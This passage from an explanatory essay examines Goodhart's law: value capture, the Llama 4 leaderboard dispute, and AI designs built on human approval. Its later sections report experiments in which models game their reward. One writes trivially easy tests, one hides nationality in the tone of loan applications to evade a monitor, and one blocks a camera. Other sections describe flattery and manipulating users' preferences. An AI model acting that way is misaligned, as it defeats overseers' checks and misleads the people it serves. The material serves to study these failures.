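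Later work suggests two ways it can start. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that showing managers a measure was enough to start it, even when their pay did not depend on the measure. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that incentives had their effect partly by changing behaviour. People paid on a measure made worse decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that the measure mattered, possibly to make sense of what they had done. Letting them explain their decisions in words reduced both the bad decisions and the change in belief.

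If Bentley is right, gaming a measure may sincerely convince someone that it was the goal. Their sincerity is then weak evidence of what the goal used to be. Asking people to write down what a measure is for before they have any reason to raise it provides better evidence.

The question is fairly simple for a manager, because the strategy belongs to the company. At the American bank Wells Fargo, the strategy was to build long-term customer relationships, and the measure was the number of products sold to each customer. Staff opened accounts that customers had never asked for, and Michael Harris and Tayler (2019) describe the bank's managers as having replaced the strategy with the measure. A manager there who truly believed that more accounts meant better relationships was still mistaken.

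### What if the metric becomes what a person wants?

Cases involving a person's own goals are harder to judge, because people can change their goals. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives an example in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative of his was planning a long trip to Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, and looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which are step-counting wristbands. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target.

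Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where a person's values are rich, subtle or still forming, and a simplified version from their surroundings comes to dominate their reasoning unchanged. He doesn't object to using a Fitbit as a tool. Someone who sets a daily step target because she wants to feel better in her body can keep that proxy under control by checking after a few months whether she does feel better, and changing or dropping the target if she doesn't.

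Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of capture, which lead to different verdicts. In *application capture*, a person's stated values stay the same, but they apply them according to the metric. An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every article she writes by its citations. In *wholesale capture*, the metric replaces the value, as when somebody enters a career for the joy of it and ends up caring only about the money.

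The Goodhart charge works well against application capture because the academic is judged by her own goal. If she writes duller and shallower papers to get more citations, she fails by a standard she still professes. John and Shelley may be a similar case. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. If they would say at the end of the holiday that they had wanted to spend it with their friend, they missed what they wanted, and they could easily have skipped a few thousand steps to get it. Nguyen's relative lost her dinners whatever John and Shelley wanted, but she was not pursuing steps herself.

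Wholesale capture is harder to judge. Suppose John has thought about it and now wants 10,000 steps a day for their own sake. Wanting them doesn't make them any more a part of being healthy, because what health consists of doesn't depend on what he cares about. If the steps ruin his knees, he has still damaged his health, and the charge is justified if health remains one of his goals. The charge doesn't apply to his current goals only if he has stopped caring about his knees and his dinners and wants the steps regardless. Even then, it applies to the goal he had when he bought the device.

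Nguyen thinks something is wrong even then, despite John's agreement. He considers arguing that control over one's values is good in itself, but is most undecided about this option. His main argument is about results. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he holds that people find out which goals suit them by living with them for a while and noticing whether they feel interest and enjoyment or boredom and dread. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of climbing harder and harder routes, and was miserable. He then aimed instead to climb elegant routes with as much control as he could, and came home from climbing trips happy. Had he kept to the official scale of difficulty, he would have stayed unhappy pursuing a standard that suited other people.

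A metric that comes from an institution or a mass-produced device is hard to adjust in this way. A university can compare grades across thousands of students only because the grades leave out what is peculiar to each student, and a Fitbit's wearer cannot change how it counts. Nguyen compares consenting to such a value to accepting a software licence, where the only choice is to take or leave the whole package. He doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, because the features that make a measure useful to a large organisation tend to make it a bad fit for a particular person.

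The most persuasive reply is that, even by Nguyen's standard, people may not always do worse when they adopt a metric's target unchanged. Imagine a woman who has tried swimming, tennis and dancing and given up each within a month. She adopts the Fitbit's target unchanged and hardly thinks about exercise in any other way. Five years later she is fitter, sleeps well and looks forward to her walks. Perhaps another idea of exercise would have suited her better, but looking for it took effort and she had already looked. Nguyen's argument is about how people's lives go, and hers goes well, so it gives no reason to think that she made a mistake.

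Nguyen accepts much of this. He says that value capture is not always wrong, and describes it as a trade-off between efficiency and fit whose downsides people tend to overlook. Neth similarly says that metrics distort our values by definition but also let us make decisions when our real values are too complicated to measure, so it isn't clear that they are bad all things considered.

Nguyen's argument does establish a risk. If the woman's knees begin to hurt, she needs to notice and to count the pain as a reason to change, and a person who judges her exercise by steps alone may not. But her adopting the metric doesn't show that she has lost this ability. Whether John or this woman has gone wrong therefore depends on how their lives are going and on whether they would respond if things got worse. Saying that either has gone wrong is a criticism of their goal, and it needs evidence beyond the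 fact that they pursue a metric single-mindedly.

Nguyen also discusses American law schools, which pursued different missions, such as serving poor local communities, before *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them. He relies on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who report that most schools have since dropped those missions and reorganised themselves around the ranking, because a school that fell in it soon lost donations and applicants. The ranking seems to have captured the values of many applicants, who simply wanted the "best" school on the list, but the administrators' values may not have changed. A single school that kept to its mission might have lost the money it needed to pursue it, so it is hard to say that the school had a better alternative. The schools together did have one, if they could have agreed to ignore the ranking.

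### Can anyone miss a vague goal?

Theatres and law schools at least have founding documents, but John and colleagues also apply the idea of failure to science, markets, animal courtship and the brain. In each case they describe a *regulator* that has a *goal* and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy*. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the people who brought in tails. In their account of courtship, peahens choose mates by the peacocks' displays, as if to get healthy offspring, though no peahen needs to have that aim in mind.

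They mainly claim that a system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it, that rewarding the proxy creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, and that the two will diverge unless something in the system counteracts that pressure. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. For example, if teachers who drill their pupils keep their jobs and other teachers lose theirs, drilling will spread even if every teacher is sincere.

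This explains why gaming is so widespread, but it doesn't justify a charge of Goodhart failure in any particular case. By "failure" John and colleagues mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, which is not necessarily a loss. In the benign form of Goodhart's law, for instance, the goal keeps improving. A pressure may also be too weak to matter. Whoever makes the charge still has to show that the goal did worse than it might have.

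Their examples include science, education and healthcare, whose goals they admit are hard to define. Fernández-Dols objected in reply that goals such as justice are too abstract for any single standard to capture. If nobody can say what justice requires, it may seem impossible to show that a measure of it has failed. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) goes further in one respect and holds that whether proxies "fail" or "succeed" depends on the wider view an observer adopts.

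Pernu's claim is partly right, since the verdict on the Hanoi scheme changes if one judges it by a rat farmer's goals. But once someone has said whose goal they mean, the observer has little freedom to choose the verdict. There were more rats than the officials wanted, and that is true for a rat farmer as well as for an official.

People can recognize a clear failure to meet a goal even when they can't define the goal precisely, so the objection from vagueness is also weaker than it seems. Nobody can say exactly how much noise a quiet street may have, and people will disagree about whether a street with a primary school is quiet, but they will agree that a street where someone is drilling all night isn't. Fernández-Dols's own example of mafiosi who observe Catholic rites depends on this. Neither he nor his readers have a definition of holiness, but they can all see that a man who attends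 Mass and orders murders isn't holy.

Someone who alleges a Goodhart failure needs to compare outcomes but doesn't need to define the goal. One of Neth's conditions for proxy failure, which he calls *Actual Balance*, is that some feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest level today, and that every possible outcome in which it falls to that level is worse than today. Suppose a university department starts counting publications, and the missing feature is how significant the papers are. Actual Balance then means that if the papers had no significance, the department would be doing worse research than it does now, however many it published. Agreeing with this requires ranking some outcomes above others, but it doesn't require giving each outcome a numerical value or ranking every pair.

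Even if a goal is vague about how much weight approval deserves, a charge of Goodhart failure is justified when every reasonable weight implies a loss. In the tenant's case, on the additive view, the all-substance letter scores 10 whatever weight approval has, and the all-flattery letter scores 20 times that weight. If reasonable people put the weight between 0.2 and 0.4, the all-flattery letter scores between 4 and 8, so they all agree that the tenant lost something, even if they disagree about how much. If their estimates run from 0.3 to 0.7, it scores between 6 and 14, and the charge is unproven.

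We should also expect measures to miss some goals that aren't vague. An earlier paper by Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, points out that people have to produce a measure with limited time and resources (*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*). Before accepting a paper, a journal would like to know whether other scientists will be able to repeat the result, but nobody knows that yet. A publication record can therefore fail to reflect whether a scientist's results are repeatable, even though "repeatable" is a fairly clear standard.

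Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) write in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their response to the commentaries, that the replies "confirmed our main proposition" that all these cases reflect one phenomenon. That overstates the agreement, since Fernández-Dols blamed the goals and not the proxies. His objection is a good reason to be careful with words like "failure" when the goal is a shifting agreement among thousands of people, but not a reason to give them up.

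### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

A dispute from April 2025 is a useful test case because the measure was approval itself. LMArena is a website where anyone can type a request and receive answers from two unnamed AI models. The visitor votes for the better answer and then learns which model wrote each one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use for reward models. A 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance of winning a vote. AI companies advertise their places on the site's leaderboard, and customers use it to choose between models.

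On 5 April, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that it had scored 1417 on LMArena, second only to Google's best model. The score came from a different version, which Meta called an "experimental chat version" in the announcement and described in a chart note as "optimized for conversationality". Visitors to LMArena had been voting for long, chatty answers full of emojis, and the downloadable model wrote much plainer ones.

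LMArena responded within days that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd.

Meta's defenders had a point. LMArena ranks models by votes, so tuning a model to win votes is not in itself cheating. The votes were real, and nobody had bribed the voters. If the leaderboard measures which answers people like, a company that gets people to like its answers has succeeded at it.

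But this defends only the tuning, not the way Meta used the score. For a business deciding which model to build on, the score was only an indicator of how well people would like the model it could get, and the score was for a different model. The loss to that business is clear, and Meta could have avoided it without giving up much, by submitting the model it released or releasing the model it submitted. This also undermined LMArena's goal of telling the public how models compare, because even an accurate score doesn't do that if the public can't use the model.

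Whether the tuning failed the *voters* is a separate question, and there is less evidence on it. A voter who wanted a pleasant chat and chose the friendlier answer got what she wanted, but one who wanted a correct answer and mistook length and confidence for knowledge did not. Votes don't record what the voter wanted or whether she checked the answer. LMArena's early analysis found that style and tone had mattered a good deal, which is consistent with both cases. Showing a Goodhart failure here would require evidence that voters would withdraw their votes after checking the facts, or that the same model could have given them better answers with less charm.

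Whether this was a Goodhart failure for Meta depends on what Meta wanted. If it wanted to build the most useful model, the experimental version may have done no harm, since it was a side project and need not have made the downloadable model any worse. If it wanted a good reputation, the score helped for a few days and then hurt. Meta evidently wanted more from its public model than pleasing people in conversation, since otherwise it would have released the version that pleased them most. Instead, it used the votes for that version to advertise the public model.

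At the end of the month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues criticized the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked, and that Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. This can raise a score without making anyone like the model more, because every score is partly luck. In one example from the paper, two identical copies of a model scored 17 points apart. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score among 27 identical copies will be about 20 points too high on average.

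LMArena disputed parts of the paper and argued that private testing helps developers find out which version people prefer. Both sides can be right, depending on whether the 27 versions really differ. If they do, releasing the best-liked one gives people a model they like more. If their scores differ only by luck, the company gains 20 points but the public doesn't benefit. New votes after the release show which is the case, because only real differences last.

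Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open models together had received just under 30 per cent. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its success rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test built from LMArena requests, but didn't improve its results on a separate test of general knowledge. They interpreted this as tuning to the leaderboard rather than general improvement. This is a fair warning for customers whose requests are unlike the ones on LMArena, but it is less worrying for the people who send those requests, because learning what they ask for is part of serving them. An AI model judged the answers in the LMArena-based test, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would have liked them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete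 on the leaderboard, which is a reason to check their estimates but not to dismiss them.

After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena said that it was updating its policies so that others could reproduce its results. It later began to mark scores from pre-release testing as preliminary. These changes address the customer's complaint because they tie the score to a model that people can use and replace lucky votes with new ones.

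In 2025 it also made a correction called *style control* the default. For two answers A and B, the corrected formula predicts the vote from

(r(A) − r(B)) + γ × (s(A) − s(B)),

where r is the model's score, s describes the style of the answer, such as its length and its use of headings, bold type and lists, and γ (gamma) is how much voters favour that style. The site estimates γ from all the votes and ranks the models by r alone. A model that wins only because its answers are longer no longer gains from it.

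This helps a customer who regards length and layout as distractions. But a visitor who voted for an answer because its headings made it easy to follow had a good reason, and the correction discounts it along with the bad ones. LMArena can calculate from the votes how strongly people favour headings, but not whether they have good reason to. The basic correction also doesn't cover friendliness or emojis, so it would have left much of the experimental Maverick's appeal in place.

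## How can an AI system be built to pursue a goal that includes approval?

LMArena's style correction adjusts votes after people cast them. A developer can also decide in advance what role approval plays in an AI system's goal. The system can treat approval as evidence of what a person wants, as the standard for choosing what to do, or as one requirement among several. Each design avoids some of the failures of maximising ratings, but all three face a harder problem when the system can change what a person approves of.

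### Feedback as information

In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI assistant work towards a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, h, a; θ),

where s is the situation, h is what the person does, a is what the assistant does, and θ (theta) stands for what the person wants. The assistant starts with a probability for each θ it considers possible and revises these probabilities as it watches her. A thumbs-up is one of the things she can do, so it is information about θ. Collecting thumbs-ups doesn't in itself earn any reward.

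Suppose the tenant may want either a firm letter or a friendly one, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. It shows her a firm draft. If she wants a firm letter, there is an 80 per cent chance that she clicks thumbs-up. If she wants a friendly one, there is a 20 per cent chance that she does so anyway, and otherwise she clicks thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the probability that she wants a firm letter is

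0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80 per cent.

Now suppose the assistant adds a compliment on how well she explained her case, and knows that compliments win over 60 per cent of the people who would otherwise have clicked thumbs-down. The chance of a thumbs-up rises to 92 per cent if she wants a firm letter and to 68 per cent if she doesn't. A thumbs-up now raises the probability only to

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.68) = 57.5 per cent.

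A thumbs-down lowers the probability to 20 per cent with or without the compliment, but the compliment makes a thumbs-down much rarer. If the assistant then writes the final letter in the tone that seems likelier, it picks the right tone 80 per cent of the time without the compliment and 62 per cent with it. So an assistant whose goal is to get the letter right has a reason not to flatter her, while one whose goal is to get thumbs-ups has a reason to do so, because the compliment raises their share from 50 to 80 per cent.

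This design treats the click only as evidence about the goal, but it can treat approval itself as part of the goal, because θ can include wanting a letter that she is glad to sign.

The calculation works only if the assistant knows how people respond to compliments. Otherwise, it will be 80 per cent sure when it should be 57.5 per cent sure. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the need for an accurate model of human behaviour is one of two obstacles that had confined assistance games to very simple problems. The other is the computation needed to plan under uncertainty.

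They tackled both in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and it learned that placing blocks loses points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the house and the person's next moves, and plans with those predictions. In tests with a simulated person, the resulting assistant built about 26 per cent of the house, compared with about 3 per cent for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. It also cut the person's actions from 245 to 179.

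Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that after they knocked down one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

In an earlier attempt to give the standard method a clearer signal, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Those blocks are part of the finished house, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

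The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn what people want from their actions, even when there are enormously many possible goals. It did not test flattery, since the assistant couldn't give compliments and the blueprint determined whether each block was right. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch a method in which a second language model judges the conversation against a description of the task that the assistant never sees. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score. But the judge's score would be another proxy, and the description would have to include things the tenant may discover only when she reads a draft.

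### Approval as the standard for acting

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to think through every action, because the agent predicts his ratings.

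An assistant told only to get a tenant's deposit back might forge a message from the landlord's bank. An approval-directed assistant with the tenant as its overseer would reject the forgery if she would condemn it, even though nobody had forbidden it. It judges an action by whether she would approve, so it has no separate definition of success that it could meet in a way she didn't intend. Christiano also expected mistakes in such a system to be easier to correct. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. An approval-directed system would resist only if it expected its overseer to approve of resisting.

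As in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, the verdict is the only standard, so the assistant can't fail by that standard if it correctly predicts what the tenant would approve of. But the tenant wants her deposit back, and the assistant can fail badly at getting it.

Long reflection would help her catch only some mistakes. With a free afternoon, she would find out that a court case cited in the draft doesn't exist, but she might never notice a subtle mistake about the notice period. Christiano suggested giving the overseer help from other AI systems, which works if that help is reliable. The assistant also has to learn about considered judgements from the ratings people actually give, many of which are hasty. And it can influence the judgement it is trying to predict, for example by attaching a long, persuasive note that improves her opinion of the letter without improving the letter.

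### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a related idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise its reward for the current step plus all the rewards it can expect later. MONA trains it to maximise only

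reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

The system can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from preparing a trick that will earn a reward later.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An evaluator rewarded it for valid and correct tests, and the program's reward depended on passing those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from whether the program's reward could influence how the model learned to write tests.

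In another experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly moved.

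The third was a grid puzzle in which a system earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinarily trained system blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA system pushed in one, as its designers intended.

The researchers built all three settings to make cheating possible, and in the programming experiment they told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve. The results therefore demonstrate the mechanism, but we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

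MONA depends on keeping results out of the overseer's approval. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each rewritten application on how well a fixed copy of the model then decided the loan. The model went back to hiding nationality in the application's tone, because this improved the copy's decisions.

MONA conflicts with the case for informed approval because it deliberately keeps the overseer from learning what the help led to. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose reducing sycophancy by showing overseers a simulated outcome before they judge an answer. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal and argue that for very capable future systems it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with sycophancy by other means. Which approach is better depends on the task. The tenant learns something useful from finding out that her letter failed. An assistant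 that writes one letter has little opportunity to rig the result, but a system that manages her finances for a year has many opportunities.

MONA doesn't stop an assistant from flattering someone in a single answer, as the researchers acknowledge. It can also discourage good actions whose value an overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging by foresight would probably have marked it down. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems that existed when they wrote, both because of this drawback and because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

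### Approval among other requirements

AI companies' published standards treat approval less systematically. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has included a passage against sycophancy since early 2025. It says the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time". When a user asks for a critique, the assistant should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". An October 2025 update added that models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with mental distress.

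Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants its model Claude to have, relies more on judgement. Under it, Claude should consider what a person is asking for, the aims behind the request, her right to make her own decisions, and her long-term wellbeing. Claude should not flatter people or try to make them dependent. Whether a person's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether she would endorse it "on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who has said she wants to improve may be worse off if Claude does all the work.

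Both documents give a user's wishes considerable authority, but neither makes pleasing the user the goal. Under the constitution, if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude should voice its concerns and then usually make the fix she asked for. This is close to the threshold form of the goal, in which help has to be acceptable to the person but extra approval adds nothing. The constitution's test of reflection is close to informed approval, and it has the same weakness as Christiano's proposal because the model has to guess what the user would think.

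Listing several requirements avoids giving all the weight to one part of the goal. But it doesn't specify how much each requirement counts when they conflict, and a written standard affects a model only if training follows it. The Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, but the rewards used in training had encouraged it.

### When the system can change the person

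All these designs rely on a person's wishes or judgement. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the system's actions change that person. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob values being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values being shown one at +100.

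A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from converting him over three steps, which is more than it gets from leaving him alone. Over a single step, it would do better to leave him alone. If only his final opinion counts, converting him is the better choice even over one step, because he ends up pleased with what happened. Carroll and colleagues compare standard training on human feedback to counting only the final opinion, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

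Counting only a person's original preferences can trap him, although it seems safer. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. This approach can also harm someone by giving him what he first wanted. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this original preference encourages him, and he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

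Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or leave the later person miserable |
| The person as he would have been without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and may still change them for the worse |
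| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the development of his preferences unchanged | May allow the system to do very little |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Allows clickbait, which pleases people at once and erodes their trust later |
| One version of his preferences that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice, and pursuing those preferences may still change him |
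| Every version he could become, each of which must prefer the system's behaviour to inaction | Often allows only inaction, as with Bob |

An assistance game normally treats the person's preferences, θ, as fixed, so an assistant might take Bob's new enthusiasm as evidence of what he had always wanted. The design of an approval-directed agent needs to specify whether the Bob who reflects is the one from before or after his interests changed. MONA removes the incentive to change him for the sake of later rewards, but an answer that changes his mind immediately can still earn approval. The constitution's test has the same gap, because Bob the conspiracy theorist might endorse his new interests after long reflection.

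The formula can't determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit stories in which the influence seems desirable. For example, Bob could be a child who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing. The numbers don't record whether he can still examine his new preferences and give them up.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that the last standard in the table would often recommend doing nothing. They would let systems influence people within limits. A system could move someone's preferences only so far and so fast from a baseline, such as the preferences she would have developed without the system or, in education, with a human tutor. On average, it also couldn't worsen the factual errors behind those preferences. They also want the person to endorse what happened, judged by the preferences she ends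 up with.

That last requirement alone would allow what happened to Bob, for the same reason that counting only his final opinion does. The rule about factual errors would probably protect him, since conspiracy theories tend to be false. It would not protect the student who lost her standards because her assistant praised every essay, since she may have no false beliefs. The cap on influence might protect her, but it would also restrict a good teacher unless somebody chose the baseline well. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline or the size of the limits, and they present the framework as a starting point rather than a tested method.

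### Do people run on approval?

Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offered a possible explanation in late 2025. He thinks the human brain has an innate "approval reward", alongside the rewards that make food pleasant and pain unpleasant. A woman feels good when she notices that a friend is pleased with her. Later, imagining what the friend would think has the same effect, so she takes pride in keeping a promise that nobody will check.

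Byrnes contrasts this with pressing a reward button whenever a robot is seen to follow a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want people to *notice* it following the rule, which it could achieve by deception. A person's imagined friend knows everything she knows, so it would disapprove of a trick that could fool a real friend. If Byrnes is right, people already pursue something like informed approval, though the prevalence of flattery suggests they do so imperfectly.

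Byrnes thinks this difference explains much of the disagreement about whether AI will be dangerous. People expect a capable machine to care what others think because nearly everyone they know does. Today's language models behave somewhat this way, he says, because they imitate human writing. He expects more powerful future systems to be trained mainly by reinforcement learning and to lack an approval reward unless programmers deliberately build one in, which nobody yet knows how to do.

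Some readers doubted the explanation itself. Byrnes suggests that someone saving for a car is motivated largely by the pride they already feel in the plan. One reader replied that other motives explain saving better, and that it was unclear which predictions set the theory apart from its rivals. The second objection is serious because almost any behaviour can be attributed to an imagined friend's approval.

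Others doubted that an approval reward would make an AI safe. People can't rewrite their own brains and usually find it hard to fool one another, but a very capable AI might be able to rewrite itself and deceive people. It would also have to care about the right people's approval. One reader pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of what they eat, and a powerful AI might regard human opinion in the same way. It might also adopt the opinions of a powerful group or a cruel majority. Another reader thought that even a reliable desire for human approval would be bad to build in, much as a machine that maximised smiles would be bad for people who want to smile because they are happy. Byrnes shares several of these worries. He doesn't claim that an approval reward would work in such an AI, but says he has no proof that it couldn't.
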